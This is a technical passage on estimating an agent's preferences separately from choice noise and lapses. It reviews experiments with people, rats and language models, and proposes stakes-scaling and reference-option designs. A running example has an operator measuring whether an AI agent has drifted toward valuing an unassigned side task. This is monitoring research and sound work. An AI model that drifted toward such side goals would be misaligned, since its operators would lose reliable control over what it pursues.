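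The fitted lapse rate was a poor estimate of the true one, since lapses are rare and only those on easy trials are detectable. This hardly matters to a researcher who only wants the slope, but an operator who wants to know whether an agent has started to lapse needs many choices at high stakes.

### Preferences that fluctuate

An agent's values can also vary from one occasion to the next. *Noisy Preferences in Risky Choice* (Bhatia and Loomes, 2017) compares this "preference noise" with "response noise", which enters after the agent has valued the options and includes the softmax rule. In one example, a person chooses between a sure $5 and a 50% chance of $10. The person values a payoff x at x^a, where a is drawn uniformly between 0.4 and 1.4. The average a of 0.9 implies a slight preference for the sure amount, but with softmax noise added, the person takes the gamble 53% of the time.

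Higher stakes do not remove this kind of noise. In the example, the person prefers the gamble on the 40% of occasions when a is above 1. Multiplying both payoffs by a large number makes each choice follow the person's preference at that moment, so the sure amount's share levels off at 60%. An experimenter using the ceiling formula would infer a lapse rate of 80%, even though the person considered the values every time.

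Choices in which one option is better in every respect avoid this confusion, because a person whose attitude to risk fluctuates will still prefer $10 to $5. Bhatia and Loomes note that people sometimes choose plainly worse options, which preference noise alone cannot explain, but do so far less often than a model with only response noise predicts. For an AI agent, a ceiling test could offer the same task for 4 points or 2 points, with everything else equal. Mistakes that persist at high stakes are then much more likely to be lapses.

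Fitting a model with the wrong kind of noise also biases estimates of what people want. When Bhatia and Loomes simulated people with both kinds of noise and fitted a model with only response noise, risk-neutral people appeared risk-averse, and strongly risk-averse people appeared less risk-averse than they were.

### Rats whose lapses depended on reward

The ceiling test assumes that lapses do not depend on value. Pisupati, Chartarifsky-Lynn and colleagues (2021) tested this assumption in rats in *Lapses in perceptual decisions reflect exploration*. On each trial, a rat heard clicks, saw flashes, or both, for one second at a rate between 9 and 16 per second. It earned 24 microlitres of water if it went to the right-hand port after a rate above 12.5 per second or to the left-hand port after a lower rate.

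The rats' error rates levelled off above zero even when the signals were very clear. Lapse rates, summed across the two ends of the curve, averaged 0.06 with both clicks and flashes, 0.17 with flashes alone and 0.21 with clicks alone. A constant rate of slips in movement would have produced the same figure in all three conditions. Inattention could explain the difference if two signals hold a rat's attention better than one. To check, Pisupati and colleagues kept both signals but fixed the flashes at 12 per second, which gave almost no information. The rats lapsed more, although the trials were just as noticeable.

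Pisupati and colleagues then changed the reward on one side only:

| Change on high-rate trials | Rats | Trials | Errors on the clearest high-rate signals | Errors on the clearest low-rate signals |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Correct choices earn 36 microlitres | 3 | 6,976 | Fell | No change |
| Correct choices earn 16 microlitres | 3 | 11,164 | Rose | No change |
| Wrong choices earn water half the time | 5 | 34,292 | Rose | No change |

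If these errors had been slips unrelated to value, none of the changes should have affected them. If the rats had been guessing after missing the signal, the guesses would have shifted toward the more rewarding port, changing the errors on both sides. Pisupati and colleagues instead propose that the rats were exploring, meaning that they sometimes tried the other port because they were unsure what each action was worth. In their model, the error rate on the clearest signals is

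1 / (1 + exp(r/τ))

where r is the reward for the correct choice and τ rises with the rat's uncertainty. This is the softmax rule applied to a choice between r and nothing. By this formula, a rat that errs 5% of the time for 24 microlitres would err 1.2% of the time for 36 and 12.3% for 16.

The groups were small, but another comparison supports the explanation. On 6% of trials, a light showed which port held the water, and the rats chose correctly about 99% of the time, whatever the reward. Their few errors fit the definition of a lapse better than the errors on the main task do.

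These results limit how an experimenter can run the ceiling test, but they do not refute it. A clearer signal makes the rat surer which port gives water, but the difference in value between the ports still can't exceed one drop. Softmax errors can therefore also level off when an experimenter makes choices easier without increasing the reward. Likewise, an experimenter testing an AI agent can't use clearer instructions in place of higher rewards.

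The test also needs at least two high levels of stakes. Suppose an agent with no unscaled preference picks the better option 95% of the time at one level. Doubling the stakes should raise this to 99.7% if all its mistakes are softmax errors, and leave it almost unchanged if they are lapses at a constant rate. An intermediate result is ambiguous, because the agent may make both kinds of mistake, or it may lapse less when more is at stake. If accuracy levels off below 100% even when one option is plainly better, that is good evidence of lapses, but accuracy that keeps rising does not rule them out.

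### Unreadable replies, refusals and favourite labels

Language models produce several kinds of reply that can act as lapses, and their effect depends partly on how the experimenter records them. Suppose the software cannot read 4% of a model's replies as a choice, whatever the stakes. Counting these replies as mistakes caps the measured rate of correct choices at 96%, and replacing them with coin flips caps it at 98%. Dropping them removes the cap, and does not bias the measured rate if they are equally likely whichever option the model would have picked.

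Refusals may well depend on the option. If a model refuses half the time when it would otherwise have chosen the side task, dropping the refusals raises the assigned task's share from 88.1% to 93.7%. This adds 0.69, the logarithm of 2, to the log odds at every level of stakes, as an unscaled preference would. The model may dislike the side task, but an analyst who drops the refusals cannot tell where the extra preference came from. Counting refusals as a separate outcome avoids this problem.

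*Jointly Modeling Preferences and Imperfect Decision-Making in Large Language Models* (Abels, Fernández Domingos and Lenaerts, 2026) cites earlier studies showing that language models' choices can also vary with the order of the options. A preference for a position or label may add a constant to the log odds, which large payoffs can overcome. Or it may be a lapse that always favors the same position, where the model sometimes picks the first option regardless of its content.

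Swapping the order on half the trials balances either form, but pooling the results can turn a bias into apparent noise. For example, a model might have log odds of 2 for the better option, plus a constant bias that adds 1 to the log odds of whichever option comes first. It picks the better option 95.3% of the time when that option comes first and 73.1% when it comes second. The pooled rate is 84.2%, which looks like a temperature 20% higher than the true one. Averaging the log odds from the two orders, 3 and 1, recovers the original 2.

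If the model instead picks the first option automatically on 10% of trials, pooling the two orders gives the same 95% ceiling as ordinary lapses. If the order is never swapped, this habit also moves the switching point, unlike evenly split lapses. For an agent with log odds of 3s − 1 whose assigned task always comes first, the observed switching point would fall from 0.33 to 0.26, and the assigned task would appear to have become more attractive.

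### Fitting lapses, precision and repetition together

Abels and colleagues built a model that estimates several kinds of imperfect choice alongside an agent's preferences. They applied their Preference-Behavior Model to Gemma 4 31B, Muse Glimmer 30B and Qwen 3.8 27B, which played three games about shared resources with a scripted partner. In each round, the language model received ten tokens and chose a whole number from 0 to 10, such as how many tokens to contribute. Leaving aside its terms for planning ahead, the probability of action a is

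P(a) = (1 − ε) × exp(q(a)/τ + h × R(a)) / [sum over all actions c of exp(q(c)/τ + h × R(c))] + ε/11

Here q(a) is the value of action a, and 1/τ is the decision precision. R(a) is 1 if the agent took action a in the previous round and 0 otherwise, so h measures the tendency to repeat an action. In a lapse, the agent chooses each of the 11 actions with equal probability.

Having 11 actions helps to separate lapses from softmax noise, because softmax errors cluster near the best action while lapses scatter evenly. How much it helps depends on the payoffs. In the public goods game, contributing a token costs the player between 0.025 and 0.475 tokens, depending on the scenario. At a temperature of half a token, a purely selfish player in a single round is about 13,000 times less likely to contribute all ten tokens than none at the highest cost, but only 1.6 times less likely at the lowest. Softmax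 errors therefore look much like lapses when the cost is low.

Repetition is easiest to confuse with precision when the same action is best in every round, because habit and a careful decision then lead to the same choice. First-round choices help separate the two because there is no earlier action to repeat. Abels and colleagues also ran 100 of each game's 500 scenarios ten times each, partly to help estimate precision and lapses.

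The three terms may still not be separable in practice. Abels and colleagues report no parameter recovery, the standard check of refitting a model to simulated choices, and acknowledge that fitting everything jointly "does not establish a unique separation" between preferences and decision-making. The full model generally predicted choices in unseen scenarios better than simpler models did. But none of these comparisons removed the lapse term or the repetition term alone, so the improvement doesn't show that either estimate is right. The model's success in predicting choices across games doesn't show this either, because different mixtures of lapses and noise can make similar predictions.

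The lapse rate ε covers only random-looking choices among valid answers, because Abels and colleagues retried invalid replies up to three times and then dropped them. The fitted model also has no term for a favourite number. If a language model tends to answer 5 or 10 regardless of the payoffs, this will appear in the fit as lapses, low precision, repetition or preferences. The scenarios varied individual returns and environmental effects, but never multiplied all the payoffs by a common factor. Doing so would show whether the apparent lapses persist when the stakes are higher.

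## Evidence on whether people choose more consistently when stakes rise

The rescaling designs described so far assume that the choice temperature τ stays the same when the experimenter multiplies the payoffs, but it may not. Someone who is careless with 10 cents at stake may concentrate with 100 euros at stake, or may get used to large sums and make as many mistakes as before. Experiments mostly find that higher stakes improve accuracy slightly, but much less than they would if τ stayed constant.

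### Three ways noise could respond to stakes

The table shows how often an agent would pick the better option if its noise stayed fixed, grew in proportion to the payoffs, or fell because it tried harder when more was at stake. The agent has no unscaled preference, and its log odds of choosing the better option are 2 at the original stakes. The last row assumes that τ falls with the square root of the stakes multiplier s.

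| Noise | Log odds | s = 0.25 | s = 0.5 | s = 1 | s = 2 | s = 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fixed | 2s | 62.2% | 73.1% | 88.1% | 98.2% | over 99.9% |
| Proportional to payoffs | 2 | 88.1% | 88.1% | 88.1% | 88.1% | 88.1% |
| Falling with effort | 2s^1.5 | 56.2% | 67.0% | 88.1% | 99.7% | over 99.9% |

Noise that grows more slowly than the payoffs gives a curve between the first two rows.

The log odds in the second row stay at 2 as the stakes rise. An analyst who wrongly assumes fixed noise would conclude that the agent does not care about the payoffs and has a strong preference, unaffected by the stakes, for the option that happens to pay more.

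An agent could also produce a flat line by rescaling the payoffs, for example by judging each one relative to the largest on offer. Its payoff weight w then falls as the stakes rise, while τ stays the same. Rescaled payoffs and noise proportional to the payoffs predict different choices if the agent also has an unscaled preference. For the earlier agent with log odds of 3s − 1, proportional noise gives (3s − 1)/s, which is still zero at s = 1/3. Rescaled payoffs give 3 − 1 = 2 at every level, so there is no switching point. An experimenter who lowers the payoffs until choices split evenly will therefore find the right switching point even if noise varies with the stakes, but not if the agent rescales the payoffs.

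### Matching pennies with larger payoffs

McKelvey, Palfrey and Weber (2000), in *The Effects of Payoff Magnitude and Heterogeneity on Behavior in 2x2 Games*, tested whether people respond to payoff size as the softmax rule predicts. They used lopsided versions of matching pennies. In their Game A, one player chooses Up or Down and the other chooses Left or Right, with these payoffs:

| | Left | Right |
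|---|---|---|
| Up | 90 for the Up/Down player | 10 for the Left/Right player |
| Down | 10 for the Left/Right player | 10 for the Up/Down player |

Game D has the same structure, with 40 in place of 90.

In a Nash equilibrium, neither player can gain by changing strategy alone. In Game A, this means one player chooses Up 50% of the time and the other chooses Left 10% of the time. Multiplying all the payoffs by the same number does not change these percentages.

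The logit version of quantal response equilibrium predicts that the size of the payoffs does matter. In this theory, each player follows the softmax rule and correctly allows for the other's noise. Let p be the probability of Up and q the probability of Left. Then in Game A

log odds of Up over Down = (90q − 10(1 − q)) / τ

log odds of Right over Left = (10p − 10(1 − p)) / τ

With τ = 10, solving the two equations together gives Up 89% of the time and Left 31% of the time. If all payoffs quadruple and τ stays at 10, the percentages fall to 74% and 13%, much closer to the Nash equilibrium, but if τ quadruples too, they stay at 89% and 31%.

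McKelvey, Palfrey and Weber found little support for the predicted effects of payoff size. When they extended the theory to let players differ from one another, it fitted the data significantly better.

The result counts against a single fixed temperature shared by all players, but predictions for a game rest on more assumptions than predictions for a solitary choice. Suppose the Up/Down player faced a machine that played Left 31% of the time whatever the payoffs. Quadrupling the payoffs would then raise the share of Up from 89% to over 99.9%. Against a human opponent whose choices also become less noisy, the theory predicts a fall to 74%, because the opponent plays Left less often. The prediction for each player therefore depends on the other's noise and on whether each correctly guesses how the other will play. If the prediction fails, any of these assumptions may be wrong.

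Risk aversion may also limit how much higher stakes affect choices. Goeree, Holt and Palfrey (2002), in *Risk Averse Behavior in Generalized Matching Pennies Games*, refitted 4,800 choices from these games with a model in which a payoff x is worth x^(1−r). They estimated r at 0.43, close to the 0.42 and 0.44 they found for two other sets of matching pennies games. With r = 0.43, quadrupling a payoff multiplies its value by only 2.2, so higher stakes would have a weaker effect even if τ were constant. The estimated noise varied much more than r, from 0.010 to 0.150 across the three sets, although differences in their payoffs make these figures hard to compare.

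A more direct comparison also found no clear effect. In *Incentive Magnitude Effects in Experimental Games*, Pulford, Colman and Loomes (2018) had two groups of 47 people play the same 12 games, with all payoffs five times larger for one group. Choices did not differ significantly in any game. With groups of this size, the share choosing a given option would have to differ by about 20 percentage points to be statistically significant. In one game, the share making the most popular choice fell from 60% to 43%, but this difference was not significant.

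### Paying people to look more carefully

Experiments with a single decision-maker avoid the complications of games and let researchers test whether people make fewer mistakes at high stakes because they pay more attention. In economic theories of rational inattention, people decide how much information to gather by weighing the effort it takes against how much it would improve their choices.

One version of this theory leads to the softmax rule with a constant temperature. Suppose that one of two equally likely answers is correct, and that a correct choice earns r and a wrong one nothing. Let the cost of information be κ times the amount by which it reduces uncertainty, measured by Shannon entropy. The person then chooses an accuracy p to maximise

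p × r − κ × [ln 2 + p ln p + (1 − p) ln(1 − p)]

Setting the derivative with respect to p to zero gives

ln(p / (1 − p)) = r / κ

The left side is the log odds of a correct choice, so κ plays the role of τ. Matějka and McKay (2015) established the general link between this cost function and softmax choice. When one option looks better in advance, the log odds also include a term for how often the person picks each option overall. This term is not divided by κ, so it resembles the bias in the model of Cerreia-Vioglio and colleagues.

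In this model, people work harder as the reward rises, and their log odds grow in proportion to the reward, so a constant temperature does not imply constant effort. The log odds would grow faster than the reward only if effort increased more than the model predicts.

In *Experimental Tests of Rational Inattention*, Dean and Neligh (2018) tested this prediction with 52 people. In each trial, participants saw 100 balls, each red or blue, and had to judge whether 49 or 51 were red. There was no time limit, so anyone willing to count could get every answer right. A correct answer earned 5, 40, 70 or 95 points, and each point added one percentage point to the chance of winning $40. Participants did 50 trials at each reward level.

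The table gives approximate accuracy for the whole group, with the temperature that the formula above implies at each level.

| Reward in points | Correct answers | Log odds | Implied temperature in points |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 67% | 0.71 | 7 |
| 40 | 71% | 0.90 | 45 |
| 70 | 72.5% | 0.97 | 72 |
| 95 | 75% | 1.10 | 86 |

Raising the reward 19-fold, from 5 to 95 points, increased the log odds of a correct choice by only about half. People were right 67% of the time for 5 points. If the temperature had stayed constant, they would have made one or two mistakes in a million choices for 95 points.

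Pooling people with different costs of attention can make a group's accuracy seem to respond too weakly to rewards, but Dean and Neligh found the same pattern in individuals. They compared 221 pairs of reward levels, each pair within one person. Accuracy rose significantly less than the constant-cost model predicts in 66 pairs and significantly more in 8.

Diminishing returns to money do not seem to explain the weak response either. Dean and Neligh paid participants in chances of winning a prize, which in theory makes the value of a reward proportional to its points. This may not work in practice, since Goeree and colleagues found the usual degree of risk aversion in earlier games that paid in lottery tickets. But even with risk aversion of r = 0.43, the log odds of a correct choice would have risen more than fivefold, enough for 98% accuracy at 95 points.

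In another of Dean and Neligh's experiments, 23 people judged whether the number of red balls in a display fell in the lower or upper half of a range centred on 50. Their accuracy rose by about 3 percentage points for each ball further from 50. This also contradicts the constant-cost model, which implies that mistakes depend on payoffs and not on how similar the possible answers look. Experimenters who change the stakes should therefore keep the difficulty of the choice the same, or they will mix up the two effects.

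Dean and Neligh fit the responses to reward better when they raised the entropy-based cost to a power, and the best-fitting power was about 4. With this cost function, each further gain in accuracy adds more cost than the last, which acts like a temperature that increases with the stakes. Caplin and Dean's earlier paper, *Behavioral Implications of Rational Inattention with Shannon Entropy*, also reported that people respond less to incentives than the constant-cost model implies.

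Reviews of economics experiments report similar results. Camerer and Hogarth (1999) found that higher pay usually reduced the variation in people's responses but most often left average performance unchanged. It improved performance mainly in tasks where more effort leads to better answers. Smith and Walker (1993) likewise found that rewards tend to reduce the scatter of decisions around the theoretical prediction. Incentives can make people more consistent, but the reviews do not support the stakes design's assumption that log odds grow in proportion to the stakes.

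### Getting used to the range of payoffs

People may respond weakly to larger payoffs because they judge each payoff against the others available in the same situation. Researchers call this range adaptation. In its complete form, a reward R has the subjective value

(R − lowest reward) / (highest reward − lowest reward)

Winning €1 is then worth the same as winning 10 cents if each is the best outcome in its own setting and the alternative is winning nothing.

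In *Reference-point centering and range-adaptation enhance human reinforcement learning* (Bavard, Lebreton and colleagues, 2018), 60 people learned by trial and error which of two symbols was better. The symbols could win €1 in some pairs and 10 cents in others. The better symbol paid out 75% of the time and the worse one 25%. Other pairs involved losses of the same sizes. Raising the stakes tenfold increased the share of correct choices by about 10 percentage points in one experiment and 5 in another.

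Either more noise at high stakes or rescaled payoffs could explain this small effect. A final test, in which participants chose between symbols from different pairs, helps distinguish these explanations. Participants preferred the better 10-cent symbol, worth 7.5 cents on average, to the worse €1 symbol, worth 25 cents on average. Noise alone could weaken a preference for the more valuable symbol but not reverse it, so participants seem to have learned distorted values.

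The adaptation was only partial. The model that fitted best gives a win of s euros the value

ω + (1 − ω) × s

where ω is the weight on the rescaled payoff. The average ω was 0.44 during learning, which makes a €1 win worth about twice as much as a 10-cent win instead of ten times as much. The rescaling also took time to develop. A model without it predicted choices better in the first half of each session, while a model with complete rescaling did better in the second half.

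This formula creates a problem for the stakes design because it makes the log odds linear in s with a positive intercept, which looks like a preference for the better option that does not scale with s. The experimenter can check by swapping which task earns more. If the preference comes from range adaptation rather than a real liking for the task, it will switch to whichever task now has the higher payoff.

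Later studies support partial adaptation. Bavard and Palminteri (2023), in *The functional form of value normalization in human reinforcement learning*, compared pairs of options worth 14 and 50 points with pairs worth 14 and 86. Doubling the gap had no significant effect on how often 50 participants chose correctly, but this is weak evidence because the task was easy to learn. In the more informative final test, participants chose a 50-point option less often if they had learned about it alongside an 86-point option than if it had been the best in its group. They still preferred 86-point options to 50-point options that had been the best in their group, so the original payoffs still had some influence. In a larger multi-country study, *Outcome context-dependence is not WEIRD*, 561 people chose correctly about 80% of the time whether the options' expected values differed by 5 points or by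 half a point.

The reversed preferences have other possible explanations besides range adaptation. *Action repetition biases choice in context-dependent decision-making* reanalyses several of these datasets to examine whether people favour symbols just because they have chosen them often. *Intrinsic rewards explain context-sensitive valuation in reinforcement learning* proposes that people also get satisfaction from achieving the goal of the task, however much money it brings. Its model fits better on average than range adaptation, though both reproduce the main pattern. All three explanations add an influence on choice that does not grow with the payoffs, so if any of them is correct, an analyst who attributes the whole response to w and τ could be wrong.

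### Mixing the stakes within a session

Dean and Neligh presented each reward level in a separate block of trials, which gave participants time to get used to that level. Mixing high and low stakes in an unpredictable order can limit this adaptation.

To see why this helps, suppose that an agent divides each payoff by M, the average stakes multiplier over its recent trials. If its log odds were 3s − 1 without adaptation, they become

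log odds = 3s/M − 1

In a long block at one stakes level, M equals s, so the log odds are always 2 and the stakes appear to have no effect. If the experimenter mixes stakes of 0.5 and 1.5 equally, M stays near 1. The log odds are 0.5 at low stakes and 3.5 at high stakes, so the agent chooses the assigned task 62% and 97% of the time, respectively. Slow adaptation still affects the overall slope, but it affects high-stakes and low-stakes trials equally.

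The experimenter must also use the same mix of stakes on every date being compared. Doubling the stakes in the example to 1 and 3 would raise M to 2 and move the switching point from 1/3 to 2/3, even though the agent's underlying values had not changed.

Adaptation can also be too fast for mixing to average out. In *Multiple timescales of normalized value coding underlie adaptive choice behavior*, monkeys' choices adapted to recent rewards, and a model combining several timescales explained this. If the last one or two trials have a strong influence, M will vary even in a mixed session. The experimenter can balance the order so that each stakes level follows every other level equally often, and include the previous trial's stakes in the analysis. With a language model, starting each choice in a fresh conversation removes the influence of earlier trials, but not any response to the payoffs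 in the current prompt.

People can still attach rescaled values to particular options when high and low stakes are mixed. Bavard and colleagues found range adaptation even though they mixed high-stakes and low-stakes pairs, so that participants rarely saw the same pair many times in a row. Each symbol always came with the same partner and the same possible payoff, which let participants learn its value relative to that setting. The stakes design should therefore offer the same tasks at every level of stakes and state the payoffs each time.

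Mixing stakes across trials also does not prevent an agent from adjusting within a single trial. In *Single-trial dynamics explain magnitude sensitive decision making*, Pirrone, Wen and Li (2018) showed 21 people two groups of dots and analyzed the trials on which both groups had the same number, from 12 to 36. People responded about 3 milliseconds faster for each extra dot, even though the numbers came in random order. The overall level of reward in a session had no detectable effect. The result shows that people can react to the size of the options immediately, although response times do not show whether choices became noisier, and identical options have no correct answer. People could also decide to concentrate as soon as they see a large payoff. No ordering of trials can rule this out, because the agent has to know the payoffs before they can influence its choice.

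## Adding options of known value

Changing the stakes is a poor way to study an agent whose noise depends on them. The experimenter can instead leave the choice of interest alone and add reference options whose value to the agent is known or stays fixed. The experimenter then measures where the value of the option under study, called the target, falls relative to theirs. More noise makes this position harder to measure but does not by itself change it.

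### One reference with an adjustable payoff

Suppose an operator wants to know how much the drifting agent values the side task. The operator offers it a choice between the side task and a filler task, such as sorting files, that the agent neither likes nor dislikes. The filler pays x points. If the side task is worth v to the agent in total, then

log odds of the side task over the filler = (v − w × x) / τ

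The operator raises x until the agent picks each task half the time. This switching point is x* = v/w for any τ, and it gives the side task's value in points.

With the earlier values of w = 1.5 and τ = 1, the side task's 2 points are worth 3 to the agent, and its liking for the task adds 1. The switching point is therefore 4/1.5, or 2.67 points. Doubling the temperature doesn't change it. Doubling the liking moves it to 3.33, and lowering the payoff weight to 1 moves it to 3.

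These results match those from rescaling, but this method works in more situations. Rescaling cannot reach the switching point when the task the agent likes more also has the higher stated payoff, whereas a filler's payoff can always be raised. The method also works when the target has no stated payoff, and diminishing returns do not matter as long as the agent prefers more points to fewer.

Buecheler, Berbeglia and Guo (2026), in *A Cue's Hidden Price*, used this approach to measure how sales messages influence AI shopping agents. They showed language models two closely matched products, one with a message such as "Only a few left in stock." They then raised the price of that product in steps, up to 26% above the other's, to find the premium at which the models chose it half the time. At equal prices, six of the messages each led the models to choose the product at least 95% of the time,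 so they looked equally strong, but the premiums that offset them ranged from 1.6% to 21.4%.

A model that always picks the first option listed will choose each product half the time at every price if the experimenter balances the order, so a 50% share does not always mark a switching point. The experimenter should check that the share is clearly above 50% at low prices and clearly below it at high ones. Buecheler and colleagues left Llama-3.1-8B out of their comparisons between models because the order of the products drove its choices.

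They also warn against comparing premiums without considering how strongly each model responds to price. A model whose choices barely depend on price will accept a large premium for even a weak message. Comparisons over time have the same problem, since the switching point x* = v/w may rise either because the target gained value or because points lost value.

### Two references and a scale between them

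With two reference options, the experimenter does not need to adjust any payoffs. Call them R0 and R1, where R1 is the one the agent prefers, and write r for the reward of each option as before. The target's place on the scale between them is

place = (log odds of target over R0) / (log odds of R1 over R0) = (r(target) − r(R0)) / (r(R1) − r(R0))

Both log odds have τ in the denominator, so it cancels. A place of 0 means the target is worth as much as R0, and a place of 1 means it is worth as much as R1. The place can also be below 0 or above 1.

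Suppose the log odds of being chosen over R0 are 1 for the target and 2 for R1, so the agent chooses them over R0 73% and 88% of the time. The target's place is 0.5, halfway between the references. If the log odds later fall to 0.5 and 1, the target's place is still 0.5. Either the agent has become noisier or it has lost interest in everything to the same degree.

If the log odds instead fall to 0.8 and 1, the target's place rises to 0.8, so it has gained value relative to the references. But the agent now chooses the target over R0 only 69% of the time, down from 73%, so someone who looked only at this pair would think the target had become less attractive.

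The references should differ clearly in value, because dividing by log odds close to zero magnifies every error. But if the references are too far apart, lapses distort the estimate, because they reduce larger log odds proportionally more. If an agent lapses on 10% of its choices, log odds of 1 and 2 would appear as about 0.89 and 1.68, which moves the target's estimated value from 0.50 to 0.53. An increase in lapses can therefore look like a small gain for the target.

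### What makes a reference's value known

For an option to have a known value, the agent must value it stably. Telling an AI agent that an option gives 3 points does not ensure this, because the agent may not value points at all.

How much the experimenter can conclude depends on how stable the references are. If the reward gap between R0 and R1 has stayed the same, any change in the log odds between them must come from the temperature, τ. A fall from 2 to 1 then means τ has doubled. Log odds of 0.8 for the target now correspond to a reward gap of 0.8 × 2 = 1.6, compared with 1 before, so the target's advantage over R0 has grown by 60%. This separates noise from reward completely, but it relies on the assumption that the gap between the references did not change.

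Without that assumption, the experimenter learns only the target's place relative to the references.

### Drift in the references

A reference option that changes value can make it look as if the target has changed. Suppose the rewards start at 0 for R0, 1 for the target and 2 for R1, with a temperature of 1. R1 then falls to 1.25 and the temperature rises to 1.25, while the target stays at 1. The log odds of choosing each option over R0 become 0.8 for the target and 1 for R1, the same as in the example where the target gained value.

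A third reference, R2, can reveal this. In the table it starts with a reward of 3, which puts it at 1.5 on the scale.

| State of the agent | Target over R0 | R1 over R0 | R2 over R0 | Place of target | Place of R2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 1 | 2 | 3 | 0.5 | 1.5 |
| Temperature doubled | 0.5 | 1 | 1.5 | 0.5 | 1.5 |
| Target gained value, temperature doubled | 0.8 | 1 | 1.5 | 0.8 | 1.5 |
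| R1 lost value, temperature rose by a quarter | 0.8 | 1 | 2.4 | 0.8 | 2.4 |

In the last row, the place of R2 moves from 1.5 to 2.4, so at least one reference has drifted. We can't tell which from this figure alone, because a fall in R1, a rise in R2 or a rise in R0 could each have caused the change. If only one has drifted, a fourth reference would identify it, because the spacing of the other three would not have changed.

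More references do not help if they all drift together. The third row of the table has at least two other explanations:

- The temperature stayed at 1, the gaps between the references halved, and the target's advantage over R0 shrank by only a fifth.
- The temperature doubled, every reference lost 0.6 in value, and the target did not change.

In both cases the references keep their relative spacing, so the check detects no problem. This is most likely to happen when all the references depend on the same thing. For example, if they all give points and the agent comes to care half as much about points, the gaps between them will all halve. If R0 gives nothing, a target unrelated to points will then seem to have doubled in value relative to R0. Using different kinds of references, such as some that give points and some that the agent likes for other reasons, makes the check more likely to detect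 a shared drift.

### Outside options and prices in economics

Economists who study consumer demand also measure value against a reference. In a simple model of a shopper,

log odds of buying over not buying = (q − α × price) / τ

where q is the product's value to the shopper and α is the weight on price. Not buying is the outside option, and the model sets its value to zero. The ratio q/α is the price at which the shopper is equally likely to buy or not, known as willingness to pay. It is another switching point, so τ cancels.

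Setting the outside option to zero gives the scale a starting point, and the price gives it a unit. A starting point alone does not separate reward from noise. In *Efficient Inference for Inverse Reinforcement Learning and Dynamic Discrete Choice Models*, van der Laan, Bibaut and Kallus (2026) discuss fixing the reward of a reference action, such as an outside option, at zero, but they still have to set τ to 1 by convention.

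Assigning zero to the outside option is harmless at a single date, but it can mislead when comparing two dates. A household that has just bought a coffee machine has less reason to buy another, so not buying has become more attractive. If a model keeps the value of not buying at zero, its estimates will show a drop in the value of every coffee machine on the market.

### Slot machines with fixed payoffs

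Psychologists have included fixed-value options in experiments on how people explore. Gershman (2017), in *Deconstructing the human algorithms for exploration*, distinguished two ways uncertainty could affect choices. People might add a bonus to the value of uncertain options, which would shift their preference toward those options. Or uncertainty might make their choices more random, which would flatten the curve relating choices to value.

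Gershman later designed a task to separate the two effects. Gershman and Tzovaras ran it with 116 people in *Dopaminergic genes are associated with both directed and random exploration*. Each person played 30 games of ten choices between two slot machines. Each machine was labelled either safe, meaning it paid the same number of points every time, or risky, meaning its payoffs varied around a fixed average. Participants did not know the amounts in advance, but they could learn what a safe machine paid by trying it once.

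When one machine is safe and the other is risky, an uncertainty bonus favours the risky one. Swapping which machine is risky should therefore shift the curve sideways. When both machines are risky, neither gains an advantage, but people are less sure of both values than when both are safe. If uncertainty makes choices more random, the curve should flatten without shifting.

In *Dissociable neural correlates of uncertainty underlie different exploration strategies* (2020), Tomov, Truong and colleagues repeated the experiment with 31 people in a brain scanner. Both studies fitted a probit curve, which, like the softmax model, has an intercept and a slope, but assumes normally distributed noise. The table shows how strong the evidence was for each effect.

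| Comparison | Study | Change in intercept | Change in slope |
|---|---|---|---|
| Which machine is risky | Gershman and Tzovaras | p < 0.001 | p = 0.08 |
| Which machine is risky | Tomov and colleagues | p < 0.001 | p = 0.8 |
| Both safe or both risky | Gershman and Tzovaras | p = 0.25 | p < 0.001 |
| Both safe or both risky | Tomov and colleagues | p = 0.04 | p = 0.07 |

The larger study found the predicted pattern. The smaller one found a clear preference for the risky machine but only weak evidence for a flatter slope, and the intercept moved slightly, though it should not have.

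The slope may be flatter with two risky machines because people learned less about which machine was better, rather than because their choices were noisier. Gershman and Tzovaras considered this possibility and found that a model in which uncertainty adds randomness fitted the choices better than one without that effect, which suggests that poorer learning was not the whole explanation.

Fixed payoffs do not show whether people are choosing more randomly or care less about the points. Carriers of one gene variant had flatter curves across all conditions, which Gershman and Tzovaras interpret as more random choice, but the points may have mattered less to these people. Behaviour can also change over time when payoffs are fixed. In *Dynamic computational phenotyping of human cognition*, people who repeated a version of the task over several weeks chose the better machine increasingly often,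 even when both machines were safe.

### When an added option changes the other choices

If the experimenter puts the target and both references in a single menu, the two-reference formula also requires that adding R1 not change the log odds between the target and R0. The softmax rule implies this, because the ratio between two options' probabilities depends only on their own rewards. Economists call this property independence of irrelevant alternatives.

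People often violate the softmax rule's prediction that adding an option leaves the odds between the existing options unchanged. In a standard example, a commuter drives half the time and takes a red bus half the time. The city then adds a blue bus that is identical except for its colour. The softmax rule predicts that the commuter will choose each of the three a third of the time. But a commuter who does not care about colour will still drive half the time and split the other half between the buses. The log odds of driving over taking the red bus rise from 0 to 0.69, although neither option has changed in value.

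In *The Innate Economic Preferences of Language Models*, Buchanan and Foster tested twelve language models for such effects. The models chose between two investment portfolios, each described by its expected return and its risk. Buchanan and Foster then added a third portfolio with a lower return and a higher risk than either of the others, so it should have been irrelevant. They measured the effect with the index

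2 / (1 + exp(|D|))

where D is the change in the log odds between the two original portfolios. The index is 1 if the log odds stay the same and approaches 0 as the change grows.

Average scores ranged from 0.122 for Gemma 4 31B to 0.920 for Llama 3.1 8B. By the formula, these correspond to changes in the log odds of about 2.7 and 0.16. The true average changes must be at least this large because the index is a convex function of the size of the change. A change of 2.7 would turn an even split into 94 to 6.

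When one portfolio had both a higher return and a lower risk than the other, every model favoured it. The models' rankings across separate pairs were also consistent, with scores between 0.857 and 1, so they had not simply misunderstood the portfolios. The added portfolio changed how strongly the models preferred one option to another, and the two-reference design depends on that strength.

Llama 3.1 8B scores higher than Gemma 4 partly because it responds less to returns. One extra percentage point of expected return raises the log odds by up to about 1.5 in Gemma but by only 0.04 in Llama. Dividing the changes above by these figures gives an effect worth at least 1.8 percentage points of return for Gemma and at least 4.2 for Llama, so a high score does not necessarily mean that the added option had little effect in terms of value.

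The scores of the Claude and GPT models may also exaggerate the problem. Buchanan and Foster had to estimate these models' choice probabilities from repeated choices, whereas they read those of the seven open-weight models directly. Sampling error in these estimates makes the log odds appear to change even when they do not, which lowers the index.

The cause of the effect is unclear. Buchanan and Foster suggest it is linked to the models' preference for certain positions in the list, but the scores for the two problems correlate at only about 0.24 across their twelve models. They also averaged over different orders of the options, so a constant preference for one position cannot explain the result.

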